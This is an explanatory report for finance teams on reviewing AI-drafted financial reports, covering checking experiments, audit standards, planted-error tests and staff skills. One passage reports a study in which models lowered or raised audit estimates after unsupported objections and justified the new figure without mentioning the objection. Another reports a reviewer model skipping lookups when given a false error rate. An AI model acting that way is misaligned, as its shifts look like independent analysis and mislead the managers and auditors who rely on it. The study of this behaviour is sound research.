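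An ordinary program with 15 fixed checks raised no false alarms and found about half the errors, including every mismatch between the three statements. It makes sense to run such a program first, then give the AI model the checks that need more judgement. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have replaced the strongest models in Panda's test and may raise fewer false alarms, but a team would have to test this.

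### A checker that can open the records

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo tested a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and let it look up the source records, one line of a company's filing at a time. The model reviewed one-page briefs with nine figures: the revenue, net income and operating margin of three US companies for the quarter to June 2026. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a year-to-date figure in place of the quarter's.

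Under the instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each escaped error as ten hours. Checking all nine lines therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 27/600 = 4.5% of drafts were wrong. Lijo then gave the reviewer different information about the same 40 drafts, 12 of which were wrong.

| What Lijo told the reviewer | Reviews without a single lookup | Briefs with an escaped error |
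|---|---:|---:|
| 30% of drafts are wrong (true) | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| 3% of drafts are wrong (false) | 29 of 40 | 22.5% |
| 3%, with a warning to treat this figure as unverified | At least 26 of 40 | 17.5% |

With the false rate, three-quarters of the wrong drafts passed review. The warning reduced the number of missed errors by only two. In 26 reviews, the model wrote that the 3% was unverified but then checked nothing.

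The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, and missed errors only when it didn't look up such a line. This fits Lijo's mathematical model of checking, described earlier, in which a reviewer who trusts the drafts too much works faster and misses more errors.

A finance team can avoid the problem by requiring a lookup for every figure. When Lijo gave the reviewer no error rate, the reviewer checked every line of 20 drafts. All 20 were correct, but drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having a stronger model write the brief alone. Even so, the experiment's 540 sessions would have cost only $9.27 at list prices, so a full check is cheap compared with an hour of the finance manager's time.

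The experiment tested one reviewing model on errors that a single lookup could expose. A false explanation for a fall in profit would have been harder to catch, because no line of a filing contradicts it.

### How AI models respond to disagreement

Suppose an AI checker estimates that the pump maker should set aside £50,000 for customers who may not pay. The finance manager says this seems too high, and the checker lowers it to £30,000. The manager may take the new figure as independent support for their view, although their own remark prompted the change.

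In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) tested for this behaviour in audit judgements, using 12 settings of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model acted as a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated an amount such as the allowance for unpaid debts. In one case, the company had recorded $850,000, while the audit team expected about $1.95 million. A follow-up message said that somebody considered the estimate too high or too low, but gave no reason.

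Objections from the partner in charge of the audit changed some estimates in all 12 settings, and objections from a colleague of equal rank or a reviewer at another firm did so in 11. The client's CFO had much less influence. The GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered an estimate because the CFO called it too high. When the CFO also hinted at a job, the OpenAI and Anthropic models nearly always described the hint as a threat to their independence.

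After an objection, the GPT-6 models and Opus 5.5 changed their estimates almost only towards the more cautious figure, whereas most of the other models changed theirs in both directions. A manager who only ever asks whether an allowance is too low could therefore keep pushing it up. The models usually justified a new estimate from the case documents without mentioning the objection, so the change could look like fresh analysis.

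Wang's cases had no correct answer, so he could measure how far the estimates moved but not whether they got worse. He didn't have models challenge one another, but he warns that two AI agents reviewing each other's work might agree out of deference instead of evidence. He suggests telling the model to treat an objection without evidence as a request for evidence, though nobody has tested that instruction yet. The instruction should still let the model revise its estimates, because most of the models did so sensibly when the case included supporting documents.

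### Dividing the work

The AI checker needs the draft, the company's definitions and access to the source records. It also needs the original request, because even the best agents often misread their instructions. A person should supply a list of what the report must contain to help the checker find omissions. For every figure, the checker should give the account, period and amount it found, so the finance manager can see which lines it skipped.

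The checker should work in a new conversation that doesn't include the drafting model's reasoning, the preparer's opinion of the draft, the finance manager's own expectation or any claim about how often drafts are wrong. If two models check the same draft, neither should see the other's flags until both have finished. In a pilot that Song describes, AI reviewers that could see earlier conclusions simply confirmed them.

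To limit false alarms, the checker should give, with each flag, the record that contradicts the draft and the size of the difference. A second pass can then remove weak flags. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 list possible mistakes in published AI papers and then check its own list for false alarms. In a sample of 60 papers, people confirmed 263 of the 316 remaining flags, or 83%. However, the system found only 60% of 90 planted errors. Any filter can also discard real errors along with false alarms, so the finance manager should look at the discarded flags for the most important figures. Running the checker on some reports known to be correct will show how often it raises false alarms.

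A person still has to settle disputed flags by opening the record, because asking the checker again may only change its answer. The person should also check some of the figures the checker passed, look for omissions neither the checker nor the list caught, and ask the operating staff about causes. In the pump maker's case, the checker could find the wrong distribution costs and the 5% discount in the records, but the finance manager would still have to call the distributors.

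## Signing off, keeping a record and testing the review

Somebody has to approve the pump maker's report before it goes to the directors. The finance manager checked the figures, but also rewrote most of the commentary and replaced the forecast of 11,664 pumps with one of 9,000. The finance manager therefore partly prepared this version, and nobody has reviewed the changes yet. The CFO is a better person to approve it, after asking how the finance manager arrived at 9,000.

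### Who should sign

The signer needs enough knowledge of the business to recognise a wrong explanation, access to the records, and the authority to send the report back. Auditors apply a similar test to internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing those controls, they ask whether the person performing a control has the authority and competence to do it well.

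The person who prompted the AI shouldn't sign off on the analysis. An analyst who asked for a comparison with "last year" knows which year they meant and may not notice that the AI used a different one. If they also chose the most convincing of three drafts, they are already inclined to believe it.

A similar separation applies to agents that make accounting entries. Suppose an agent matches invoices to orders, posts the entry itself when it is at least 95% confident of the match, and sends the other matches to an accountant for approval. If the accountant can also change the threshold, they can lower it to 80% on a busy day, and the agent will post many of those entries without approval. A dishonest accountant could add a rule that lets a friend's invoices skip approval.

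COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) therefore recommends separating the people who configure an AI system from those who approve its output. COSO is a joint body of five US accounting and auditing associations, and many companies base their controls on its 2013 framework. In the 2026 paper's example of an agent like this one, several people must approve any change to the threshold, and someone then checks a sample of the new entries.

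Enforcing the separation in the accounting system is safer than writing it into the agent's instructions. Kenneth Paqvalén of Aptitude Software told CFO Upside that controls should be built into the accounting process, "not left to a prompt". For example, the ledger can let the agent's account prepare entries but not post them. Irina Berkon, CFO of the blockchain company Metallicus, would do the same with payments, letting an agent request one but not approve it.

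A team of three may not have enough people for all these roles. AS 2201 recognises that small companies may use other controls instead, as long as those controls work. One analyst could prompt the AI and another review the draft, swapping roles the next month. The company's outside accountant could approve changes to the agent's settings.

### What to record

A bare approval might read "Board report reviewed and approved, 9 October". The CFO can't learn from it whether anyone opened the ledger or called a distributor. A useful record for the pump maker would look more like this:

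| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| People | Who prompted the AI, who reviewed the draft and who approved the report |
| AI model and request | The model's name and version, its settings, the full request and the original draft |
| Inputs | The quarter's results and the budget; the analyst did not supply the July price list |
| Sources | Ledger account 6200, July to September; invoices for each model of pump; distributors' stock figures |
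| Checks done | Traced every figure; reconciled the three statements; called the two largest distributors |
| Errors found | Distribution costs covered nine months; a £0.06m plug in other liabilities; "strong demand" and "firm pricing" were false |
| Changes made | The finance manager rewrote the commentary and cut the forecast to 9,000 pumps |
| Open doubts | Distributors may keep their extra stock; the cash forecast still assumes sales of 11,664 pumps |

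The last entry is a reason for the CFO not to sign yet. The finance manager corrected the forecast cash balance to £0.46m before changing the sales forecast, so the cash figure is now out of date. A record of the approval alone would not have shown this.

The company needs to keep the original draft because the same request may produce a different one next time. Recording the model's version helps if an error turns up later. If the pump maker finds that one version often uses year-to-date columns by mistake, it can check every report that version drafted for the same error.

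COSO also suggests recording disagreement between reviewers. For instance, if the head of sales still expects to sell 11,000 pumps, the directors may want to know why. COSO suggests keeping more detail for important reports than for minor ones, and describes the aim as "traceability, not paperwork". The AI system can automatically save its own version, the request and the inputs, so the reviewer has to write down only the checks and their results.

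A record of what the reviewer found is better evidence of a check than a tick. Anyone can tick "distribution costs checked" without opening the ledger. A reviewer who writes "£0.15m, account 6200, quarter column" has probably looked, and someone else can confirm the entry in a minute. But software can also fill in such entries, so a detailed record doesn't prove that a person did the check.

### A failed review at Deloitte

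In 2025, the accounting firm Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government on a system for enforcing the rules on welfare payments. According to Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI*, the report cited studies that didn't exist, falsely quoted a judge and included a made-up reference to a court decision. An expert in welfare law noticed the errors after publication. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee and published a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used generative AI.

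Deloitte's report was not financial analysis, and an invented footnote is easier to detect than a false explanation for a variance. A reviewer who looked up every reference would have found that some of the studies didn't exist. The failure therefore resembles an incomplete tie-out, although it is unclear whether the reviewers checked only a few references or none.

The government said that the recommendations hadn't changed, so the false references may not have affected them. That doesn't make the original review any better, because the reviewers couldn't have known that the errors they missed would be harmless.

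Abdul Ghani, an accounting manager at the telecoms company Ooredoo Qatar, describes similar cases at Deloitte Canada, EY Canada and KPMG. EY Canada recalled a report on loyalty points in May 2026 after an investigation suggested that AI had invented up to 60% of its references. The report also contained a contradiction that a reader could have found without checking the sources. Its summary valued the whole market at more than $200bn, with 30% to 50% of the points unused, but later pages valued the unused points alone at more than $200bn.

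Ghani suspects that people did review these reports, but only loosely and with methods meant to catch human mistakes. He recommends checking inputs and sources by hand, comparing the figures with one another, and labelling which passages the AI wrote. Labels would also help the pump maker's CFO, who needs to ask different questions about the original draft than about the finance manager's changes.

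### US rules on financial reporting

The most detailed rules on testing a manager's review concern the published accounts of companies listed in the US. US law requires these companies' managers to assess internal controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also report on those controls. A finance manager's monthly comparison of results with the budget may be one of the controls, so the auditor may test it. The rules don't cover a board commentary that isn't used to produce the published accounts.

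AS 2201 ranks four ways to test a control. From weakest to strongest, the auditor can ask people about it, watch them do it, inspect the documents or perform the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. An amendment that takes effect on 15 December 2026 leaves these tests unchanged.

*Considerations for Audits of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2013), a staff alert from the regulator PCAOB, explains how to apply the standard to managers' reviews. According to the alert, a signature provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review works. The absence of known errors in the accounts isn't enough either, so auditors have to test the review directly. The staff issued the alert in response to poor audits. In 46 of the 309 audits that inspectors examined, the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion on the company's controls. The alert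 is staff guidance and creates no rules of its own.

The staff also explain what makes a review precise enough to catch a material error. Comparing revenue by product is usually more precise than comparing the total, and a low threshold for investigation is more precise than one close to materiality. A procedure that detects errors is generally more precise than one that only identifies and explains differences. This last point matters more with AI, which can write an explanation for every variance, so a reviewer who checks only that each variance has one will rarely catch an error.

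COSO's voluntary guidance explains when a manager is relying on AI. Suppose an AI system matches entries to supporting documents. A manager who approves the entries after looking only at the system's output is relying on the AI, and the company should keep the request, the settings and the model version as evidence. If the manager repeats the matching for all the entries or a sample, COSO doesn't count this as reliance, and the company may need less evidence about the AI. By the same reasoning, a finance manager who accepts an AI checker's result without opening any records is relying on the checker.

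Fewer companies may soon need an auditor's report on their controls. Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal* explains that in May 2026 the US securities regulator proposed exempting companies with less than $2bn of shares in public hands, and those listed for less than five years, from this requirement. The Center for Audit Quality cites the regulator's estimate that about 60% of the companies now subject to the requirement would be exempt. Managers of exempt companies would still have to assess the controls.

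### Banks and the EU

SR 11-7, the best-known US guidance on model risk, no longer applies. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with the revised guidance described earlier. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that the new guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI.

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for examiners that covers generative and agentic AI. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that examiners may consider whether people approve consequential decisions and whether the bank's records are good enough to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions. The framework creates no new requirements, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that its wording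 is mostly permissive, describing what a bank "may" document.

The OCC's framework ties the strength of controls to the possible harm. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports the example of a simple agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By that standard, most variance commentary would be low risk unless the bank used it for an important decision.

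US regulators were already asking banks how they approve AI agents' actions and whether they can audit the agents' decisions before the framework came out, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, and it mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. High-risk systems include those that assess a person's creditworthiness or price their life or health insurance, but a system that produces a company's variance report or cash forecast would normally not count. The duties for high-risk systems also haven't taken effect yet.

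### Planting errors to test the reviewer

Having a second person repeat the review is the strongest test in AS 2201, but that person may miss the same errors as the first. A company that plants errors knows what the reviewer should have found. The test could work like this:

1. Someone other than the preparer and the reviewer plants errors in a draft and keeps a list of them.
2. The reviewer checks the draft as usual, knowing that the company runs such tests but not when.
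3. The keeper of the list counts the planted errors found, the real errors found and the correct passages wrongly flagged.
4. The keeper restores the original values before anyone else receives the report.

The last step needs care, because a planted error left in the report becomes an escaped error. Planting errors in a copy of an old report is safer, but the reviewer may recognise the report.

Suppose the pump maker plants two errors in each of ten monthly reports, and the reviewer finds 13 of the 20. The detection rate is 13/20 = 65%, slightly better than the average in the published experiments. But 20 errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%. If the company plants 80 errors and the reviewer finds 52, the rate is still 65%, but the interval narrows to about 54% to 75%.

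A company should therefore be slow to conclude from a better test result that its reviewers have improved. If a reviewer always has a 65% chance of finding each error, the number found in two tests with 20 errors each will differ by three or more about 40% of the time. A rise from 13 to 16 after a training course could easily be due to chance.

The other counts matter too, since a reviewer who flagged every line would find every error. Suppose the reviewer's 21 flags in the ten reports marked 13 planted errors, six real ones and two correct passages. The precision is 19/21, or 90%.

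The six real errors the reviewer found also give an estimate of how many remain. If the reviewer finds real errors at the same 65% rate, the reports originally contained about 6/0.65 ≈ 9, so about three remain. Using the ends of the interval gives between one and eight remaining errors.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

That estimate is only as good as the assumption that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Suppose the 20 planted errors were of four kinds:

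| Kind of error | Planted | Found |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong figure | 8 | 7 |
| Broken formula | 5 | 4 |
| False cause | 4 | 1 |
| Omission | 3 | 1 |

The reviewer did well on figures and formulas and badly on everything else. If 40% of the AI's real errors are false causes, 30% are omissions, 20% are wrong figures and 10% are broken formulas, the same reviewer would find only about 46% of them. Finding six real errors would then imply about 13 in total, with seven still in the reports instead of three. The results for each kind of error are based on very few examples, but they suggest where the review is weakest.

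Wrong figures are the easiest errors to plant, so a careless tester will plant too many of them. They can also be too easy to find. If the tester changes distribution costs from £0.15m to £0.45m but leaves profit unchanged, the reviewer can find the error by adding up the column. A real error of this kind would have changed the profit figure too. Panda's test of AI checkers, described earlier, had a similar flaw until he rounded the altered figures.

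Checking software can also do much better on planted errors than on real ones, as two of the spreadsheet studies described earlier suggest. But those studies used different tools and spreadsheets, so planting the errors may explain only part of the gap.

It is better to reuse mistakes the AI made in earlier drafts, with new amounts and dates. A tester at the pump maker could plant another year-to-date figure or another one-off discount that the forecast treats as permanent. But this method leaves out errors that nobody has noticed, which are probably the hardest to find.

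### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Another method uses only the real errors in a draft. Two people review it separately, without seeing each other's notes. If the first finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, with eight in common, they have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different errors.

The second reviewer found eight of the first reviewer's 12 errors, or two-thirds. If the second reviewer finds two-thirds of all errors, their 10 are two-thirds of the total, which must be 15. In general, the estimate is

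total errors = (first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors) / errors in common,

or 12 × 10/8 = 15 here. That leaves one error that neither reviewer found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some of them and seeing what share of a second catch has the mark.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If the reviewers had only six errors in common, they would have found 16 between them, and the estimated total would be 12 × 10/6 = 20, leaving an estimated four errors unfound instead of one. Both reviewers' flags need checking before the calculation, because false alarms would distort the counts.

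A more serious problem is that the method assumes the two reviewers miss errors independently. If neither calls the distributors, both will miss every error that only a distributor could reveal. The draft might contain five such errors on top of the estimated 15, and the calculation would not show them.

The estimate can be too low even without a shared habit like this. In the earlier example with five easy errors (95% found) and five hard ones (25% found), two reviewers would each find six on average, with about 4.8 in common. Together they would find about 7.2 of the ten errors, leaving about 2.8. The formula gives a total of about 7.5, which implies that only about 0.3 remain.

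Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers look for different things. A controller who checks only figures and a sales manager who checks only causes will find few errors in common, however thorough they are. The method works best when both reviewers do the same kind of check. If the estimate is much higher than the number of errors found, the draft needs another review, but a low estimate is weak evidence that the draft is free of errors.

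### Keeping a log of escaped errors

Some errors will get past every reviewer and be found later, for example when a director questions a figure, the outside auditor corrects an account, or a customer disputes an invoice. The company should log each one, because it is direct evidence that a review failed. The PCAOB's staff likewise tell auditors to consider the errors a control missed when judging whether it works.

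COSO recommends recording the problem, its root cause, the correction and the result of a later test. In one of its examples, an AI system estimated unpaid expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the system stopped recording the monthly cost. The company found the omission in its month-end variance analysis, and the close was delayed. It then added an alert for changes in billing patterns and had the controller review the system's logic at every close.

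For the pump maker, each entry should also name the check that would have caught the error. If the nine-month distribution cost had reached the directors, the entry might read "tie-out: reviewer matched the amount but not the period". Several entries like this would suggest changing how reviewers do the tie-out. If the errors were all false causes instead, the company would do better to spend more time talking to the operating staff.

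A short error log may only mean that nobody is looking for errors. The company can choose one old report each quarter and compare its explanations and forecasts with what happened. In January, for example, the finance manager can compare the forecast of 9,000 pumps with actual sales. If sales were 8,200 because a distributor unexpectedly went bankrupt in November, the forecast may still have been reasonable. But if the distributor had warned the company in September, the finance manager should log the error and use a similar one in the next test.

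## How the work and skills of finance staff change

Before AI, the pump maker's analyst might have spent four days preparing the quarterly report and the finance manager half a day reviewing it. An AI system drafts the report in minutes, but the finance manager then has to trace the figures, test the workbook and call the distributors. This checking takes up part of the time saved on preparation.

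### How much time checking takes

Datarails, which makes FP&A software, surveyed 270 chief financial officers and other finance leaders in July 2026. According to ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop*, 96% said they spent at least a tenth of their time checking or fixing AI output, and 8% said they spent more than half. They estimated that their teams spent 26% of the working week on this, or about ten hours of a 40-hour week. According to The Daily Upside's *CFOs Add AI Fact-Checking to Duty List*, all of them worked at companies with at least 1,000 employees and $100m in annual revenue, so the figures may not apply to a business the size of the pump maker.

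Datarails has a commercial interest in the result, because in March it launched a product for governing the data that AI systems receive and the financial models they produce (Fortune, 2026). The leaders also estimated the hours themselves, and few people know how a whole team spends its week. Some of the checking may not be new. A controller who spent a quarter of the week reviewing analysts' spreadsheets in 2022, and now spends a quarter reviewing AI drafts, would add to the 26% without doing more checking than before.

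Other surveys find that checking uses up much of the time AI saves, though the estimates vary. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* describes one by the document software company Foxit. Executives said AI saved them 4.6 hours a week but that they spent four hours and 20 minutes validating its output, a net gain of 16 minutes. Other users saved 3.6 hours and spent three hours and 50 minutes on validation, a net loss of 14 minutes. If some respondents had already subtracted checking time when they estimated the time saved, the true gain is larger. Workday, another software company, estimated that people lose 37% of the time saved to correcting and rewriting poor output.

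The state of a company's records seems to affect how long checking takes. In the Datarails survey, 76% of leaders whose data was spread across disconnected systems said they spent more than a quarter of their time on verification. This fits the earlier calculation, in which links to the ledger shortened checking, although companies with disconnected systems may differ in other ways too.

Finance teams spend some of their time building tools that could make later reviews faster. In interviews for IDC's survey for Sage, Permenter and Bindels found teams building exception reports, templates that map each figure to its source, and tests of whether the AI gives the same result twice. They expect staff to spend less time processing transactions and more time supervising the systems that process them.

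In a KPMG (2026) survey of 1,013 finance leaders, around 70% reported significant improvements in the speed and quality of decisions, and 64% reported more accurate forecasts. A company can verify forecast accuracy by comparing its forecasts with what happened. Better decisions are much harder to verify, and a polished report could make a leader feel better informed even if it is wrong.

### Evidence from accounting firms

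*Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, uses data from a company that sells AI-based accounting software. The study's two main parts are a survey of 277 accountants and an analysis of hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and midsize firms, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*.

The next table compares accountants who used AI with those who didn't. Most of the details come from *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes the paper at length.

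| Measure | Difference with AI |
|---|---|
| Clients supported per week | 55% more |
| Share of time spent on data entry | 8.5 percentage points lower for extensive users, or about 3.5 hours a week |
| Number of accounts used to classify transactions | 12% more |
| Time to close the books each month | 7.5 days less |

The accountants seem to have moved the 3.5 hours into talking to clients and quality assurance. Here too, people who used AI spent more of their time on checking, but that time came from typing in transactions rather than analysis. Closing the books took about three weeks on average, so saving 7.5 days shortens it by roughly a third.

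The biggest weakness of these comparisons is that the firms chose whether to use AI. A well-organised firm may adopt new software early and would close its books quickly even without it. In their study registration, Choi and Xie acknowledge this problem and plan an experiment with about 300 accountants to address it. In a pilot, accountants randomly assigned AI assistance categorised transactions faster and more accurately than the others.

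The quality measures are also narrower than they sound. A firm that splits "payroll" into salaries, bonuses and benefits has a more detailed ledger but can still put a bonus in the wrong account. The work was mostly bookkeeping, where an accountant can check a transaction against its receipt. The results are good evidence that AI can speed up routine accounting without an obvious loss of quality, but they don't show much about whether variance commentary gives the right causes.

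Accountants with more experience used AI more for categorising transactions but less for accruals, which are estimates of costs incurred but not yet paid. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, reports that senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence in a suggestion fell, while junior staff were more likely to accept suggestions it had marked as uncertain. Board commentary often has no such marking. The pump maker's draft states "strong demand" as firmly as it states the revenue, so a junior reviewer would have even less indication of which claims might be wrong.

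### Seven people at Garner Health

Garner Health has nearly 750 employees and seven accounting and FP&A staff, or one for every 107 employees. These seven rely on Claude for much of their work while the company adopts the controls of a listed business. The company also recently changed its accounting system and its auditor.

Its CFO, Jake Shuster, told CFO Upside that his staff still need "the expertise to understand what good looks like". They then have to turn that expertise into an automated process, so he looks for accountants who think about how the work should be done as well as doing it. Alyona Mysko of Fuelfinance points out in CFO Upside that a finance team that builds its own agents is building software, which it then has to maintain.

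If Garner's team spent 26% of its time on checking, like the teams in the Datarails survey, that would be about 73 hours a week, or nearly two of the seven jobs. The real figure could be much lower, since the company is smaller than those in the survey and automated its work deliberately. Shuster doesn't say how many hours his team spends on review or how many errors it misses, so his account is better evidence of how much work seven people can produce with AI than of how accurate that work is.

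### The skills that checking needs

The pump maker's draft contained errors that called for different skills to find.

| Skill | Error it exposed, or would have | How |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | Distribution costs of £0.45m | The reviewer knows that a year-to-date column covers nine months |
| Modelling | The £0.06m plug in other liabilities | The reviewer knows that every balance-sheet change needs a cash-flow entry |
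| Knowledge of the operation | The forecast of 11,664 pumps | The reviewer knows, or finds out, that the plant can make only 11,000 |
| Asking for evidence | "Strong demand" | The reviewer asks distributors how many pumps they resold |
| Willingness to object | Any of these, if the head of sales defended the draft | The reviewer sends it back and explains why |

One person rarely has all five skills, but a department can spread them across several people. The analyst might be the best modeller, and the head of production might be the only one who knows the plant's limit. The finance manager then needs to know enough about each area to see when to ask for help.

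Employers may be undervaluing the first skill. Finance leaders surveyed for Sage ranked risk, governance and decision judgement as what matters most in a finance leader hired today, valuing it nearly twice as highly as deep technical accounting, according to IT-Online's *As AI expands, finance leaders demand transparency* (2026). That ranking may suit a CFO, who can rely on a controller, but it would be risky to apply it to the controller, because someone with excellent judgement who can't read the ledger properly would accept the £0.45m.

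Erik Nakamura, CFO of the publisher and software company Daily Journal, describes three checks in The Daily Upside's *Accounting’s AI Boom Is Widening the Experience Gap*. He asks whether an analysis matches the underlying data, whether the accounting treatment is right, and whether an odd result is a real problem or only a sign of missing information. He values hands-on accounting experience in new staff because it helps them notice what is missing from a draft.

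Willingness to object depends on the reviewer's position as well as their character. A trainee who doubts a sentence in a draft the CFO had AI write has little to gain from saying so the evening before the board meets. Written evidence makes it easier to object. It is safer to tell a CFO "Every model sold for 5% less; see the invoices" than "I don't think pricing was firm." Reviewers also need the confidence to accept sound advice, as the experiments with auditors described earlier suggest.

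### Do people have to build analysis to judge it?

Today's reviewers mostly learned by doing the work that AI now does. For example, they copied the wrong column, a manager sent the file back, and they remembered the mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge warned of the same problem in automated factories in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". The operators who supervised the new systems had learned their skills by running the plant by hand, but later generations would not have that experience.

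Ian Schnoor of the Financial Modeling Institute makes a similar argument about spreadsheets. He told ICAEW that people can't get AI to build a good model unless they already know how to build one, because they have to direct it and reject its bad choices. Calvin Harris Jr., who heads New York's society of certified accountants, says in The Daily Upside's *NYCPA CEO Says Accounting Needs a New Lesson Plan* that seemingly menial tasks taught junior staff to recognise when something was wrong. Jack Castonguay, who teaches accounting at Hofstra University, sees students get correct answers from AI and mistake this for understanding.

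Others think AI will help junior staff develop faster. FE News' *The Impact of AI on Early Careers in the Accountancy Sector* argues that trainees who spend less time on repetitive processing can meet clients, interpret results and take part in business decisions earlier. It quotes Michelle Cardwell of the International Federation of Accountants, who says employers now expect second-year skills in the first year. TechRadar's *Why businesses must rethink graduate entry in the age of AI* reports a survey by the software company Intuit of 1,003 UK accountancy students and early-career finance staff, in which 90% expected AI to help them advance faster. They may well be promoted sooner, but promotion would not show that they are better at finding errors.

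Much of the disagreement is about what made the old work educational. If people learn by making the choices themselves, such as which column to use or how to forecast a cost, then reading finished drafts is a poor substitute. If they learn mainly from seeing many cases and being told what was wrong with each, AI could help, because a trainee could review 20 drafts in the time it takes to build one. But this works only if somebody knows what was wrong with the drafts and tells the trainee.

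The evidence from finance doesn't settle this. The senior accountants in Choi and Xie's study used AI more selectively, as Schnoor would expect, but they also knew their clients better and had more authority to overrule the software. In the 1993 experiment described earlier, people with more spreadsheet experience didn't find more errors, so years of building spreadsheets may not be enough. Neither study followed the same people over time to see whether they lose skill, or fail to gain it, when AI does the building.

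Evidence from other trades is also inconclusive. Two senior Microsoft engineers, quoted in IBTimes UK's *The Office Apprenticeship That Built Generations of Experts Is Disappearing*, say AI multiplies the output of experienced programmers but holds back juniors who lack the judgement to steer or verify it. This is an informed opinion, but it is about software. Programmers can often run code to see whether it works, while a finance trainee has no such test for a phrase like "strong demand".

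Junior staff can't learn by either route if nobody hires them. Hiring at accounting firms matters to finance departments because these firms train many of the people who later work there, including Nakamura, who started at KPMG. In an internal presentation, PwC projected that it would cut its hiring of US junior associates by about a third by 2028, according to an August 2025 Business Insider report cited by The Daily Upside. PwC is also holding back from automating some junior work to preserve training, according to The National's *Hidden cost of replacing junior talent with AI* (2026). Most mid-sized accountancy firms in ICAEW's research didn't expect to recruit fewer juniors overall.

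### Training people to review

A company can act before the dispute is settled, because some kinds of training make sense on either view. One is having trainees do part of the work by hand. IBTimes UK describes a real estate firm where junior staff prepare a market assessment themselves, including walking around the neighbourhood and studying its traffic, and then compare it with an AI's version. At the pump maker, a trainee could split the quarter's gap to budget into volume, price and cost before seeing the AI's commentary. If the trainee gets −£0.270m for price and the commentary mentions only material inflation, the trainee learns something about both the method and the AI.

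Having trainees do some tasks by hand takes little extra time. In OpenAI's benchmark, described earlier, experts took about five hours longer to do a task than to review an AI's version. A trainee who does one such task by hand each month, instead of reviewing a usable draft, therefore spends about five extra hours, or 3% of a 160-hour month. Trainees are slower than experts, so the extra time could be double that, but a company that saves several days a month with AI can still spare it.

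Trainees can also learn by reviewing drafts with planted errors. The company should show them the full list of errors soon after the review, which is feedback that ordinary reviewing rarely provides. The planted errors should include false explanations of cause and omissions, which reviewers find hardest to catch. Some drafts should contain no planted errors, so that trainees don't learn to object to everything.

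Castonguay expects simulations of this sort, such as mock audits and tax returns, to become a larger part of training. He compares them to the flight simulators pilots train on before flying a real plane. He would also give people case studies to solve without AI, first at the interview and then regularly on the job. A manager who sees only AI-assisted work can't easily tell how much of it the employee understood.

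Trainees need to spend time in the rest of the business to learn things they can't learn from hand-built models or simulated drafts, such as that the pump maker's distributors order early when a discount is about to end. A trainee might spend a week with the head of sales, a week in purchasing and a week at the plant, with a question to answer in each place. In purchasing, for example, they could find out how long a rise in the price of steel takes to affect the cost of a pump. They would also get to know the people they will later need to call, who may be more open with someone they have met.

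Experienced reviewers can teach a lot by explaining their corrections. The TechRadar article recommends that managers tell junior staff why they challenged an assumption or found an AI's answer insufficient. If the finance manager replaces 11,664 with 9,000 without explaining why, the trainee learns only that the forecast was wrong. Spending ten minutes explaining the distributors' stock would teach the trainee how to find similar mistakes.

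None of these programmes includes a comparison between people who took part and people who didn't. A large company could make that comparison by starting half its trainees six months before the rest, then giving everyone the same drafts with planted errors.

### Pay, deadlines and headcount

A skilled reviewer still needs a reason to check and enough time to do it. In the mathematical model described earlier, a worker can have less reason to check than the employer wants, and a bonus can widen that gap. In IT-Online's *Three steps for CFOs to turn AI time savings into business* (2026), the research firm Gartner recommends that companies hold teams accountable for saving time with AI and for redirecting it to more valuable work. An analyst whose bonus depends on hours saved can increase it by skipping checks such as the call to the warehouse.

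Gartner's list of better uses for the time includes more accurate forecasting and risk management, so a company could count checking among them. Rewarding the results of checking is harder. If the pump maker pays reviewers for every flag, it will get false alarms, and if it penalises them for every error in the log, people will stop logging errors. It would be safer to have a second person repeat a few reviews each year and include the result in the original reviewer's appraisal.

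Employers may also reward presentation more than checking. Datarails' *The CFO's Office 2.0* (2026), based on 5,000 finance job listings, reports sharply diverging salaries and a new premium on storytelling and human connection. Explaining results to a board is a useful skill, but AI drafts already read well, and a persuasive speaker can make a false explanation more convincing.

A faster close gives reviewers more time only if the deadline stays the same. Suppose the pump maker closes its books a week earlier and the board still meets on the same day. The finance manager then has an extra week to contact the distributors, who may take several days to reply. If the directors also meet a week earlier, that extra time is lost, and if they meet two weeks earlier because AI now prepares the report, the manager has less time for checking than before.

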